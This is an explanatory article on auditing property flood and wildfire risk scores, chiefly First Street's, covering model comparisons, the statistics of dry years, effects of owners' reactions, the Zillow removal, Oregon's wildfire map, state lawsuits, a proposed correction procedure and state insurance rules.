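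Carrier Management reports that Bloomberg compared First Street's flood model with one from the University of California, Irvine, for properties in Los Angeles County, and that the two matched 21% of the time. Schubert, Mach and Sanders compared First Street's data with two Irvine models in more detail in *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management*. They mapped where each model predicts at least 30 cm of water in a flood with a 1% chance of occurring each year. For each Irvine model, they then divided the area that both it and First Street's model flood by the area that at least one of them floods. The result was 24% for the simpler Irvine model and 20% for a version with more than 100,000 storm-drain inlets.

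The models agreed much better on totals. First Street's data put 495,000 people in the county's flood area and the simpler Irvine model put 425,000, a difference of 14%. The two estimates for individual municipalities typically differed by a factor of about four. A county official could therefore set a similar budget using either model, while a home buyer could get opposite answers about whether a house is at risk.

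Schubert and colleagues compared First Street with their own models but didn't use an observed flood to decide between them. In their models, they set drain capacity so that water from a fairly common storm would mostly stay within the street kerbs, as the county's design manual requires, but real drains may be blocked or undersized.

#### What disagreement proves

An overlap of 24% is less alarming than it sounds, because it excludes the places that are outside both models' flood zones. Suppose two models each put 100 of a town's 1,000 homes in the flood zone, and 40 homes are in both zones. The overlap is 40 out of 160, or 25%, but the models agree on 880 homes, the 40 in both zones and the 840 in neither. If each model's 100 homes were chosen at random, about 10 would be in both zones, an overlap of about 5%.

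If the two models are estimating the same thing, they can't both be right about the other 120 homes. Between them they make at least 120 mistakes, so at least one model is wrong about 60 or more homes. An auditor can't determine which one from the comparison, but can use it to decide which homes to send a surveyor to.

Risk models sometimes disagree because they measure different things. Insurance Journal's *Clashing Risk Predictions Cast Doubt on Black Box Climate Models* (2024) describes how the climate nonprofit CarbonPlan compared predictions from two companies, Jupiter Intelligence and XDI. In a sample of 128 Californian post offices, the companies agreed on only 12% of the locations where fire risk would increase. XDI's co-founder Karl Mallon pointed out that one wildfire model may include grass fires while another leaves them out. An auditor should check how each model defines the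 risk before counting a difference as an error.

Agreement between models can also mislead, because they may use the same data or omit the same factor. Two wildfire models could both rate a dense suburb as safe because both leave out fire spreading from house to house, as most wildfire models do.

UL Research Institutes, a US safety research organisation, published a report on the largest recent wildfire modelling exercise in October 2026. Its fire institute had asked modellers to assess two partly synthetic landscapes, one forest and one prairie, each five kilometres square. About 21 organisations combined 28 models into 20 systems, according to EconoTimes' *UL Report Finds Gaps in Wildfire Models' Community Risk Assessments* (2026). The organisers didn't rank the systems by accuracy because they had no true result to judge them against. They found that the systems were better developed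 for modelling fire spread than economic losses or harm to communities.

An auditor could still learn a lot from an exercise like this if the organisers changed one feature of a synthetic town, such as its roofs, and ran every model again. The town has no residents who could react to the scores. The auditor would learn how the roofs affect each model's score, but not whether that effect is correct.

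### What years without a flood prove

Past floods can help to decide between models, but one home's history is often weak evidence. California's largest listing service, for example, became suspicious of flood scores because many homes with very high flood probabilities had not flooded in decades. How much that counts against a score depends on the probability. If the yearly chance p is constant and the years are independent, the chance of n dry years in a row is

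(1 − p)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of flooding | Chance of 20 dry years | Chance of 30 dry years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 96% | 94% |
| 1% | 82% | 74% |
| 5% | 36% | 21% |
| 10% | 12% | 4% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.1% |

Thirty dry years at a home are hardly any evidence against a score that puts its yearly chance of flooding at 1%. At that chance, 74% of such homes would stay dry that long, and 30 dry years would be only 1.3 times as likely if the chance were 0.2%. But 20 dry years are strong evidence against a yearly chance of 20%, because they are about 70 times as likely at 1%. An auditor who had thought 20% ten times as plausible as 1% should now consider 1% about seven times as plausible as 20%.

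First Street shows the chance of flooding over 30 years, which is easy to mistake for a yearly chance. Even a 30-year chance of 99% is only about 14% a year, which leaves about a 5% chance of going 20 years without a flood.

Anyone who searches a large database for homes whose flood histories seem to contradict their scores will find some. Among 10,000 homes that each have a 20% yearly chance of flooding, about 115 should stay dry for 20 years by luck. An auditor therefore has to count every home with a given score, including those that flooded, before deciding whether the score is too high.

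Homes on the same creek flood together, so a thousand of them may provide little more evidence than one. Separate creeks provide much more. If ten creeks flood independently and each has a 1% yearly chance, the probability that all ten stay dry for 30 years is about 5%. Homes in the same canyon can also burn together. If a canyon has a 2% yearly chance of a fire that would burn every home in it, the auditor will see no losses in about 49 years out of 50.

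"Dry" also has to mean the same thing in the records as in the score. First Street counts a building as flooded when one inch of water reaches its outline, which may cause no damage and lead to no insurance claim. Its estimate also covers future years, and the past may have been safer because the climate was cooler or a car park upstream was still a field. The best test of a hazard score uses measured water levels. The auditor can run the model with the rainfall from a real storm and compare the simulated depths with the marks the water left on walls. This tests how the model simulates the flow of water, but not its estimate of how often such a storm occurs.

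### How protection misleads an audit

Tests of damage scores are harder because owners can change the damage. Suppose a wildfire score predicts 20 losses a year among 1,000 unprotected homes, and the prediction is correct. After seeing it, 600 owners fit new vents and clear brush, which halves their risk. The expected number of losses becomes

400 × 2% + 600 × 1% = 14

An auditor who compares the predicted 20 with the observed 14 will conclude that the score is 43% too high. If the modeller then lowers it, owners may stop the brush clearing that kept their homes safe.

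The reverse can happen with a score that is much too high. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 homes would burn if nobody saw a score, but an insurer publishes a prediction of 20. Half the owners expect their homes to lose value and put off repairs, and their risk rises from 1% to 3%. The expected number of losses becomes

500 × 1% + 500 × 3% = 20

The score now looks perfect, although it has doubled the losses.

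| Losses per 1,000 homes | Sound score, owners protect homes | Exaggerated score, owners neglect homes |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody sees the score | 20 | 10 |
| Predicted by the score | 20 | 20 |
| After owners react | 14 | 20 |
| Apparent error | 43% too high | None |
| Effect of the score | 6 fewer losses | 10 more losses |

An auditor with dated records of protective work can fix the first problem by using the prediction for the homes as they now stand, which is 14. Leaving out the protected homes is riskier, because the owners who do the work may be the ones in most danger. If the 600 protected homes had started with a 2.5% risk and the other 400 with 1.25%, the score of 2% would have been right on average. But the unprotected homes would have five losses where the score predicts eight, so it would look 60% too high.

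Chance also affects the result. Even if homes burned independently, a town of 1,000 homes that was expected to lose 14 a year would lose 20 or more about once in 13 years. One year of losses in a town that size is too little data to distinguish a sound score from one that is 43% too high.

### Estimating the score's own effect

Ordinary records don't contain the data for the top row of the table. To fill it in, an auditor needs homes where people didn't see the score but that are otherwise similar to homes where they did.

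#### Random and staggered display

The most reliable way to get such homes is to randomly choose who sees the score, as Redfin did with its users. To study repairs or fire losses, a website should randomly choose whole neighbourhoods instead of individual users, because buyers compete for the same houses and fire spreads from house to house.

Some people will object to withholding a warning. In Insurance Journal's *Fire Danger in LA Is All Around* (2025), First Street's founder argues that it is only fair for homeowners to have risk estimates when insurers and banks have them. A staggered launch partly addresses the objection because everyone eventually gets the score. The website shows it in a random third of counties in the first year, another third in the second and the rest in the third, with the counties still waiting as the comparison group. The last counties wait two years, which may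 be long enough to see changes in bids or permits, but probably not in flood damage.

The auditor should compare everyone assigned to see the score with everyone assigned not to. People who scroll down to a flood score are probably more worried about floods to begin with, so comparing them with people who didn't scroll would exaggerate its effect. Logs of who actually saw it are still useful. Suppose 13% of owners in the display group fit new vents, compared with 10% in the other group, and the logs show that 30% of the display group saw the score. If the score affected only the people who saw it, it raised their rate by

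(13% − 10%) / 30% = 10 percentage points

Detecting effects on losses takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20 and 14 losses per 1,000 homes, the auditor would need about 7,300 homes in each group if losses were independent. The real number would be much larger because fires destroy many homes at once. It makes sense to measure repairs, permits and lapsed insurance first, then estimate the effect on losses from what is known about each kind of protection. For instance, if a score led an extra 10% of owners to do work that cuts their risk by 40%, expected losses would fall by about 4%.

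The experiment measures only the effect of displaying the score on the website. Insurers can still see a score that is hidden there, so an owner in either group may get a higher premium because of it.

#### Cut-offs

If a score has bands, the auditor can compare homes just above and just below a boundary. First Street gives a wildfire score of 6 to a home with a 13.9% chance of burning over 30 years and a 7 to one with a 14.1% chance. The two homes face almost the same danger, so a difference in later prices or repairs probably comes from the score. The auditor needs the unrounded probabilities to find these homes.

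The comparison fails if owners can choose which side of the line their homes fall on. An unusually large number of homes just below the line would suggest that some owners had got their scores lowered. The comparison also fails if another rule starts at the same point, as the insurance requirement does at the edge of a federal flood zone.

#### Learning from ordinary records

Many companies will have neither an experiment nor a useful cut-off. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) worked out when ordinary records can reveal a prediction's effect. The records must include each person's features, the prediction they received and their outcome. Even these records usually aren't enough, because a model gives the same score to every home with the same inputs.

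Suppose yearly flood losses depend on the simulated depth x and on people's reaction to the score ŷ:

loss = ax + εŷ

If the score is always 2x and the records show losses of 3x, then a + 2ε must equal 3. The score may have no effect (a = 3, ε = 0). It may add to losses (a = 2, ε = 0.5) or reduce them (a = 4, ε = −0.5). All three fit every record, so more records from the same model won't distinguish between them.

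Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that any of three conditions can solve this problem.

- **The prediction contains some randomness.** If homes with the same simulated depth get slightly different scores by chance, the differences in their losses reveal ε. A company could add noise to its scores, though owners would have good reason to complain if the noise raised their premiums.
- **The model is more complicated than the direct link between features and outcome.** If the score is x² and the direct link is a straight line, any bend in the losses must come from the reaction to the score. For flooding this is a dangerous assumption, because damage seldom rises in a straight line with depth. An auditor could mistake the shape of the damage for an effect of the score.
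- **The prediction comes in separate classes.** A sudden change in losses at the edge of a class then reveals the effect. It applies to all homes only if the effects of the features and the prediction simply add together. Otherwise the auditor learns only about homes near the edge, and owners at the line between 2 and 3 may react very differently from owners at the line between 9 and 10.

Accidental errors might also provide some randomness. If a company places a home on the wrong street, the home gets a score unrelated to its own danger. An auditor who knows how such errors arise can use them to help separate the effect of the score from the effect of the hazard.

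The proofs assume that the score changes outcomes but not its own inputs, and that one person's score doesn't affect another's outcome. The first assumption holds fairly well for a flood hazard score, because owners can't change the terrain, but poorly for a damage score, because an owner who raises the floor changes one of the inputs. The second assumption often fails for wildfire.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on Census income data with invented reactions. When none of the conditions held, using the earlier predictions as an input made forecasts of outcomes under a new model worse. They advise caution about using such estimates to judge large changes to a model.

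Their results also show why an old audit may not cover a new version of a score. For squared error, and with the simple reaction above, a model that was the best fit under the old scores gains an extra error of

ε² × the average squared difference between the old and new scores

If ε is 0.5 and an update moves every score by 2, the extra error is 0.25 × 4, or 1. An update that moves every score by 0.2 adds 0.01. The auditor should therefore repeat the work after a large update, even if the company says the new model is more accurate.

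### Checks by income and race

A score can be right on average and still be too high in some neighbourhoods and too low in others. Comparing models won't settle who is affected, because when two models disagree, an auditor who treats either one as the truth could conclude that the other is biased. In Los Angeles, Schubert and colleagues found that their models put Black residents at disproportionately high risk in a 1% flood and disadvantaged neighbourhoods at somewhat higher risk than others, while First Street's data put disadvantaged neighbourhoods at somewhat lower risk. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, also reports that the newer modelling found more danger in dense, lower-income areas by the Los Angeles River than earlier models had.

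Real losses are a better standard, but protecting homes distorts them more in some places than in others. Suppose a sound score predicts 20 losses in each of two neighbourhoods of 1,000 homes. In the richer neighbourhood, 800 owners halve their risk, but in the poorer one only 200 can afford to.

| | Richer neighbourhood | Poorer neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted losses without protection | 20 | 20 |
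| Expected losses after protection | 12 | 18 |
| Apparent error | 67% too high | 11% too high |

The score appears biased against the richer neighbourhood, although it was correct for both neighbourhoods. The auditor should compare homes with similar protection before looking for a difference between groups.

The auditor should count false alarms and missed dangers separately for each group, since false alarms mainly hurt sellers and missed dangers mainly hurt buyers. The auditor should also estimate each group's reaction to the score separately. Showing a score might lead richer owners to fit vents and poorer owners to drop their insurance, and an average across both groups would hide that difference.

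Data on race usually describe neighbourhoods rather than households. Schubert and colleagues assigned each home the racial mix of its census block group, which generally has 600 to 3,000 residents. This method can show whether errors cluster in Black neighbourhoods, but not whether Black owners get worse scores than their white neighbours. Many residents also rent, so the person in danger may not be the one who loses money on the house.

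### What an outside auditor needs

Outsiders have had trouble getting even small samples of scores. CarbonPlan asked nine companies for data on 342 US locations. According to Insurance Journal, only Jupiter and XDI supplied it, while First Street, ZestyAI and five others declined or didn't respond. Jupiter and XDI shared their scores but not their full methods. An auditor would need much more to carry out all the checks above.

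| What the company provides | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| A definition of the target and the behaviour it assumes | Test the score against the right outcome |
| Scores for homes the auditor chooses, with coordinates and unrounded probabilities | Check locations, compare models and study cut-offs |
| Every past version, with dates and the events used to build it | Test the model on floods and fires its builders hadn't seen |
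| A way to run the model with changed inputs | See whether a raised floor or new roof has a sensible effect |
| Logs of who saw each score, and the rule for showing it | Estimate the score's own effect |

The company that makes a score won't have all the data needed to audit it. Property websites hold the display logs, insurers hold claims, and local governments hold building permits. The auditor also needs damage surveys that include uninsured homes, which are missing from the claims.

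Companies have a reasonable interest in protecting their work. Jupiter's chief scientist, Josh Hacker, told Bloomberg that the company publishes some research and uses outside experts to validate its models, but that sharing everything widely would hurt its business. An auditor can work under a confidentiality agreement and run the model on the company's computers without taking a copy. Display logs and claims need similar care because they show what individual people looked at and what they lost.

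The auditor should be free to name the company when publishing the results. GARP kept the data from its 13 companies anonymous, which may have helped persuade them to take part. But a bank reading the study can't tell whether its supplier was the one that confused Boston with Atlanta.

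## Publishing, correcting and withdrawing scores

An auditor can show that a home's score is wrong, but only the publisher can change what buyers see. The publisher decides who gets the score, what explanation goes beside it, how an owner can challenge it and when to take it down. Zillow, the state of Oregon and First Street have all faced public disputes over such decisions.

### Zillow and the California listing service

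In September 2024, Zillow agreed to show First Street's scores for flood, wildfire, wind, heat and air quality on its listings. It removed them on 14 November 2025. The removal affected more than a million listings, according to The Real Deal's *Zillow drops climate risk scores after industry pushback* (2025), which cites the New York Times.

Zillow removed the scores after a complaint from the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, a private database that estate agents and brokers pay for. *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings* (Brown, 2025) reports that Zillow gets its data on homes for sale from this service and others like it. The service's chief executive, Art Carter, told the property news site Inman that its staff had found entire neighbourhoods listed as having a 50% chance of flooding that year and a 99% chance within five years. He said these areas hadn't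 flooded in 40 or 50 years, and that most of the predictions had been online for almost five years without an update.

That is stronger evidence than most complaints about a high score on a house that hasn't flooded. A home with a 50% chance of flooding each year would have only a 3% chance of staying dry for five years, if the years were independent. But Carter didn't say how many neighbourhoods the service had found, or whether its records would include very shallow floods.

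Carter also objected that showing a home's chance of flooding can make it much less desirable to buyers. Correct scores can do this too, so the objection would justify hiding all high scores, not just mistaken ones. Agents, who earn their commission when a home sells, had made the same complaint. First Street replied that removing the scores doesn't remove the risk, and that buyers will now discover it after the purchase instead of before, according to TechCrunch's *Zillow drops climate risk scores after agents complained of lost sales*. First Street also has a commercial interest, since free scores on popular websites advertise its paid products.

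Zillow said it made the change to follow local listing rules while keeping its website the same everywhere. It didn't say the scores were wrong. Carter's published objections were about flood predictions, but Zillow took down the scores for all five hazards in every state.

The scores remained available for free. Each Zillow listing still shows the federal flood zone and has a climate section with a link to the home's page on First Street's website. Users can turn on a layer of climate risks in Zillow's map view. Redfin, Realtor.com and Homes.com kept the scores on their listings. The removal made the scores less prominent and probably reduced the number of buyers who saw them. The Redfin trial can't show by how much, because its users could see the score without leaving the page.

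Zillow could also have kept the scores and explained them better. It originally showed them near facts such as a home's price and number of bedrooms, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against First Street. When a New York couple later sued Zillow and First Street over a loss on a home sale, Zillow told the court that a score is a forecast and "not a statement of verifiable fact", an explanation that would have helped buyers if it had been on the listing.

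### Oregon's wildfire map

Oregon attached legal duties to its scores. After fires destroyed thousands of homes in 2020, the legislature passed Senate Bill 762, which ordered a statewide wildfire risk map. Oregon State University and the state's forestry department published the map in June 2022. They used simulated fires, weather, terrain and vegetation to put each property in one of five risk classes.

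The duties applied to properties in the top two classes that were also in the wildland-urban interface, where houses meet flammable vegetation. Owners there would have to keep cleared space around their buildings, and new buildings would have to meet fire-resistant construction rules. Many owners first learned of their rating from a letter. They worried about the cost of the work, their insurance and the value of their homes. Some had already cleared their land and couldn't see why it was still rated high-risk. The state withdrew the map after about five weeks.

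In 2023, the legislature reduced the five classes to three and renamed the map a hazard map. The new name was more accurate, because the map rated a property's surroundings and left out the condition of its buildings. A separate law, Senate Bill 82, barred insurers from using the state's map to cancel policies, refuse renewals or raise premiums. The state published the new version in January 2025. About 106,000 properties, or 6% of the total, were subject to the duties. After more protests, the legislature repealed the map and the duties that summer. Local governments can now choose whether to adopt the state's model rules.

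#### Why the bar on insurers did not calm owners

Senate Bill 82 stopped insurers from using the state's map but let them use their own wildfire models. Those models often use the same kinds of information, including terrain and vegetation, so a property the state rated high-hazard would often get a high private score too. Suppose an owner received the state's letter in January and a 30% premium increase in March. The insurer might have used only its own score, but the owner had no way to check. Premiums were also rising across the country for other reasons.

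The ban also did not address the owners' other worries. Buyers could still look up a property on the map, and the rules on cleared space and construction still applied.

There is little evidence that Oregon's wildfire risk map itself raised premiums. In 2022, the state's insurance regulator asked insurers whether they were using the map, and they said they weren't. They had a reason to say so, but their answer is plausible because they already had private scores and the first map was public for only about five weeks.

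The map's effect on house prices is less clear. Disclosing fire ratings lowered prices in California, so prices may also have fallen in Oregon. But the second map lasted only about half a year, so there are few sales to study. A researcher could compare homes whose rating changed between the two versions with homes whose rating stayed the same.

The repeal removed a public rating that owners could appeal, but left in place insurers' private scores, which stayed confidential and were the most likely to affect premiums. The state might have had less trouble if it had first published a draft that imposed no duties, corrected the mistakes owners found, and only then decided which rules to attach.

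### The lawsuits against First Street

Nebraska's attorney general sued First Street in a state court on 27 August 2026, and Florida's attorney general sued the company on 23 October. As far as public reports show, neither court had ruled on the allegations by early December, and First Street had not publicly answered either suit.

Nebraska brings 26 counts against First Street under two consumer protection laws. It alleges that First Street led buyers to rely on flawed predictions without telling them about the flaws. The state accepts that every model makes errors, and it doesn't ask for perfect accuracy.

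#### The alleged deception

First Street describes its results as "transparent, unbiased, and peer-reviewed" in a banner on its property pages. Nebraska argues that readers will think other scientists have checked the score for the home on the page. Elsewhere on its website, First Street makes the narrower claim that its flood and wildfire methods build on peer-reviewed research.

The state's clearest example concerns First Street's wind model. In February 2023, Matthew Eby, the company's chief executive, said it put everything it did through peer review. According to the complaint, a journal didn't receive the paper on the wind model until that August. If the dates are right, Eby's statement was wrong when he made it, but that doesn't show that any flood or wildfire score is wrong.

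Nebraska's best evidence on accuracy is a 2026 study by Dominick Dusseau, Zachary Zobel and Christopher Schwalm, which compared catastrophe models with federal flood insurance claims. By the state's account, three other companies' models came within 4% of past losses, while First Street's damage estimates were about twice those losses. First Street also predicted 1.38 times as many flooded properties as the claims showed. Some of that difference could come from counting shallow water that never leads to a claim. But insured homes are concentrated in flood zones and should flood more often than average, so the true overestimate may be larger.

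Nebraska also points out that First Street, which says it has validated its models against real events, leaves heavy rain out of its recreations of past floods. The state describes heavy rain as the main cause of flooding in Nebraska.

Other parts of the complaint are weaker. Nebraska treats federal flood maps as the standard and objects that First Street puts 1,461 properties in South Sioux City at major or higher risk, while only 91 are in the federal flood zone. But the federal maps leave out rain, so if rain is the main danger in Nebraska, a model that includes it should find more properties at risk, though not necessarily 16 times as many.

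Nebraska also misreads First Street's scale in its complaint. It calls an Omaha home's flood score of 6 inconsistent with the home's 74% chance of flooding over 30 years, because First Street gives a score of at least 6 to any home with a 99% chance. But a home with a lower chance can also score 6, since deeper water raises the score too.

Some of the mistakes Nebraska found are hard to defend. First Street's page for South Sioux City listed coastal flooding as a danger, although the city is about 1,000 miles from the sea. The company's wildfire page for McCook, Nebraska, mentioned Seattle's fire projects and reported "34 out of 32 facilities at risk". First Street later corrected the McCook page without explaining the change. These errors suggest that nobody read the city pages carefully before publication, but they don't show that the scores for individual homes are wrong.

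#### The alleged harm

Nebraska alleges that First Street's scores have forced some sellers to accept lower prices and left others unable to sell. It cites Zillow's finding that 52% of homes with high flood risk sold within about nine months, compared with 71% of low-risk homes. But Zillow found a gap as far back as 2018, before property websites showed First Street's scores. The gap has since widened, but the scores are only one possible reason.

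The complaint also draws on reviews that owners posted on the Better Business Bureau's website. One owner reports losing four sales because of a flood score. Such accounts may well be true, and research has found that scores lower the prices of high-risk homes on average. But to prove a loss on one house, a seller would have to show what that house would have sold for without the score.

The evidence on insurance is thinner. Nebraska alleges that First Street's data help insurers justify higher premiums, and notes that the company names Allstate as a client. It also cites the near doubling of the state's premiums between 2007 and 2020, but First Street released its first major report only in 2020.

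#### The alleged refusal to correct errors

Nebraska's allegation about corrections is based largely on First Street's policy. First Street's *Disputing Property Scores* says the company doesn't generally change scores at an owner's request, and that owners who dispute one shouldn't expect a personal reply. There are exceptions for owners who have a federal flood map amendment letter or a base flood elevation (the height water would reach in a 1% flood), and for buildings less than a year old. Nebraska quotes the policy in its complaint but doesn't mention these exceptions.

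The exceptions may not help much. First Street tells owners on its general help page that an amendment letter can correct the federal zone shown for their home, but that information they send in won't change the score. The company uses some of that information to improve later versions of the model. For a missing levee, First Street asks for the project's name, location and plans, and a map of the area it protects. It says new projects can go into its next update, but it gives no deadline for answering the owner.

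Nebraska describes cases where First Street removed or changed a score after press attention. In Asheville, North Carolina, a house with a flood score of 10 stayed dry during Hurricane Helene. After the owners complained to the press, First Street wrote that the house was in "an area of known limitation within our model" and removed the score. In New Hampshire, the flood score of 9 for a seller's home linked to a report for a different address. First Street corrected the address after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, and the score fell to 7.

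The New Hampshire house still had a high score, so the correction doesn't prove that the seller's home was safe. The Asheville case is more troubling because, if First Street already knew that its model worked poorly in the area, it could have warned buyers before anyone complained.

#### What the states want

Nebraska asks the court to ban the alleged deception permanently, fine First Street for each violation, and make it return money it gained unlawfully and pay the state's legal costs. Most sellers never paid First Street anything, so refunds wouldn't cover their losses on house sales. The complaint doesn't ask for a specific correction procedure, though the court could order one as part of a ban or a settlement.

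Florida makes similar claims in harsher terms. It accuses First Street of "climate chicanery" and of profiting from fake risks, and argues that faulty scores could affect residents' insurance, Claims Journal reports. MSCI, the financial data company that recently acquired First Street, didn't respond to a request for comment. Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, has concerns about First Street's marketing, but she says "scientific models can disagree without being willfully deceptive" and worries that such lawsuits could discourage companies from publishing risk data at all.

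Judging by its earlier statements, First Street might defend itself by telling owners of houses on piers that its scores don't measure damage. Eby has also said that the best test of a flood model is to compare it with real floods, including past insurance claims. That may help Nebraska, because Dusseau and colleagues made that comparison and First Street did poorly.

### What sellers, buyers and private users stand to lose

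Sellers usually know when a score is costing them money, because their agent or a bidder who backs out will mention it. Buyers who saw a low score, or no score, may not find out that the home floods until years later. A publisher will therefore hear mostly from sellers and may underestimate how much buyers need the information.

Taking down a public score doesn't stop companies from using it. According to Nebraska's complaint, First Street lists Bank of America, Fannie Mae and Allstate among its data clients. If an insurer still sees a high wildfire score after a website hides it, the buyer may first learn about the risk from an expensive insurance quote after making an offer, and the seller may still lose the sale.

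Hiding scores only from the public can leave ordinary buyers worse off than if nobody had them. Suppose two houses look the same, but expected flood damage makes one worth $360,000 and the other $400,000. If nobody can tell them apart, buyers might offer $380,000 for either and break even on average. But suppose an investor pays for the scores and buys the safer house for slightly more than $380,000. The next family pays $380,000 for the other house and loses $20,000. Buyers might eventually become suspicious and bid less, but the first ones would have no warning. This example is plausible because business buyers reacted more strongly than other buyers to new federal flood maps.

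A score that isn't accurate enough to publish can still be reasonable to use privately. An insurer with thousands of homes can use such scores to estimate its total losses, because some of the errors cancel out. But if it uses one home's score to set a family's premium, that family bears the full error. A publisher that withdraws a score because it is inaccurate should therefore warn its paying clients on the same day and tell them not to use it for decisions about single homes.

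First Street's paid reports create another inequality. Users who pay, or start a free trial, can change details such as a building's materials and see how that affects its estimated damage, but the public score stays the same. The owner of the imaginary creek house could learn privately how much raising the floor had cut the expected damage, while buyers still saw only a 9. First Street lets subscribers share reports through links, but charges extra for this. It would be fairer if First Street let owners add a verified floor height for free and showed the resulting damage estimate beside the hazard score.

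On balance, publishers should keep scores public and make them much easier to correct. Sellers have a right not to lose money because of a wrong address, but buyers shouldn't lose access to every score because some are wrong.

### A workable correction procedure

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute and must remove information it can't verify. It must tell the person the result and, on request, notify companies that recently received the old record. Risk scores could follow a similar procedure, but while records can show whether a credit card payment was late, no document can prove that a house has exactly a 2% yearly chance of flooding. Owners should therefore be able to challenge individual facts behind a score, but should need evidence from a wider area to challenge the model.

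The deadlines below are suggestions. They are shortest for mistakes that a clerk can check, because a seller can lose bidders within days.

| Problem | Evidence | Deadline for a decision | What to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong address or building outline | Parcel map or aerial photograph | 5 working days | Hazard score and damage estimate |
| Wrong floor height, basement or roof | Surveyor's or inspector's record | 10 working days | Damage estimate |
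| Missing levee or drain | Engineering plans and a map of the protected area | 30 days | Scores of all homes in that area |
| Model that performs poorly in one area | Measured water levels, burn records or an independent model | 30 days | Scores for the area, or a notice suspending them |

A history without floods shouldn't be enough by itself to lower a score, unless the predicted chance of flooding is very high. A federal map amendment letter shouldn't be enough either, because a house outside the federal flood zone can still flood, but the survey behind the letter is good evidence of the ground's height.

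Once an owner has supplied the required evidence, the website should mark the score as disputed while the publisher decides. If the publisher misses the deadline, the website should hide the number until there is a decision. This gives the publisher a reason to answer on time. Requiring evidence first prevents sellers from hiding a score just by complaining.

When an owner challenges a score, the publisher should tell them which facts it checked, what it changed and which version of the model it used, even if the challenge fails. For example, it might tell the owner of the creek house: "Your flood score is still 9 because it measures water reaching the building. We have lowered the damage estimate because your survey shows the floor at three feet." An owner who disagrees should be able to ask for a review by someone who didn't make the first decision.

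After changing a score, the publisher should send the old score, the new score and the reason for the change to every website, insurer and lender that received the old one in the past six months. Property websites can then alert users who saved or recently viewed the home, without giving the publisher their names. A notice can bring back a buyer who is still looking, but it can't help a seller who has already accepted a low offer, which is another reason for short deadlines.

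#### Keeping corrections balanced

If only sellers ask for corrections, scores will become too low on average. Suppose 100 homes in a town have scores that are too high and 100 have scores that are too low. Sellers get 60 of the high scores corrected, and nobody challenges the low ones. The town now has 40 scores that are too high and 100 that are too low, so buyers are more likely to miss a danger than before.

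The publisher should let buyers, tenants and neighbours dispute scores, as well as owners, and should raise a score when the evidence supports it. After finding an error, it should look for the same error in nearby homes. For example, if it gave one house its neighbour's location, the neighbour's score may also be wrong. Each year, it should also check a random sample of homes whose scores nobody has complained about.

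#### Cost

First Street scores every property in the United States, which may be why it doesn't answer each dispute. But if the owners of one in every 1,000 of 100 million homes filed a dispute each year, and each dispute took an hour to check, checking them all would take 100,000 hours, or the work of about 55 full-time employees. These numbers are only illustrative, and disputes about levees would take far longer than an hour, though one correction can settle many disputes in the same area. MSCI agreed to pay $120 million for First Street, so a staff of that size would be a serious expense but probably an affordable one. Clients who buy the data should pay for it, because owners shouldn't have to pay to correct someone else's mistake.

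#### When to take scores down

A publisher should withdraw as little as it can. If it can't match a score to the right building, it should remove that score. If its model fails in one valley, it should suspend the scores there and explain why, as First Street could have done in the part of Asheville where it had less confidence in its results. It should withdraw a whole type of score only when the errors are widespread, or when they consistently harm one group and it can't fix them quickly. Inman reports that Redfin, Realtor.com and Trulia decided in 2021 not to show crime data, and that a Redfin executive gave a similar reason, saying that errors in the data could reinforce racial bias.

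The number of complaints isn't a good reason to withdraw a score, because correct scores will also anger people who are trying to sell. A publisher that removes a score should leave a dated notice in its place so that buyers don't mistake a missing score for a low one.

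## Regulating how insurers use scores

California and Colorado require insurers that use wildfire scores to set premiums to show customers their scores and answer appeals. First Street, by contrast, decides for itself whether to reconsider a home's score.

California separately regulates two ways insurers use models. An insurer can use a catastrophe model to estimate the total it must collect from its customers to pay for fires. It then uses a wildfire risk model to divide that total among individual homes, so an owner on a brushy slope pays more than one in a city centre.

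### California's rule on wildfire pricing

Since 14 October 2022, California has required insurers that charge more for wildfire risk to lower premiums for properties protected against it. The rule, section 2644.9 of the state's insurance regulations, applies whether the risk score comes from a simulation, a statistical model or a simple map. Its text, in the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2022), lists 12 factors that insurers must count in the owner's favour. Five concern the building, such as fire-resistant vents and a fire-rated roof, and five concern its surroundings, such as clearing the first five feet around the walls. The other two are official designations for communities that have reduced their fire risk, including Firewise USA.

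The community credits give owners some reward for protecting their neighbours as well as themselves. The rule requires premiums to reflect the reduction in risk, but it sets no minimum discount. Each insurer has to justify the size of its discount when it files its prices with the state.

If a California homeowner's policy renews on 1 October, the insurer must send them their wildfire score by 17 August. The letter must show where the score falls in the range of possible scores, how it affects the premium and which features of the property influenced it. It must also list the measures that would lower the score and how much each would save the homeowner.

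The couple see that the insurer has recorded the wooden roof they replaced three years ago. They appeal by telephone on 20 August. The insurer must acknowledge the appeal in writing by 30 August and send a written decision by 19 September. If it denies the appeal, it must tell them they can ask the state's insurance department for help.

They also clear the brush beside the house and ask for a new score on 5 September. The insurer has 30 days to provide one, so it may not arrive until four days after the renewal. It helps owners to do such work well before the letter comes.

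If the insurer had decided to drop the couple, it would have had to send the score by 18 July, 75 days before the policy ended. If the couple appealed on 28 July, they would get an answer by 27 August, leaving five weeks to find another insurer. But even if they won the appeal, the rule wouldn't require the insurer to keep them.

The rule also leaves out scores that insurers use only to decide which homes to cover. Consumer Watchdog (2022), a Californian advocacy group, asked the state to include them, but the final text mentions only scores that affect premiums. An insurer could set prices with one score, refuse homes with another and explain only the first.

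### Colorado's 2025 law

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1182* (2025) covers scores that insurers use to set prices or to decide whom to cover. It applies to homeowner's policies issued or renewed since 1 July 2026, including those from the state's insurer of last resort. Insurers must take protective work on the home and in the community into account in both decisions, or else give discounts for it.

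| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Scores covered | Those that affect the premium | Those that affect the premium, acceptance or non-renewal |
| When a renewing customer gets the score | At least 45 days before renewal | With the renewal offer |
| When a dropped customer gets it | At least 75 days before the policy ends | With the non-renewal notice |
| New score after protective work | Within 30 days of a request | Within 30 days of a request |
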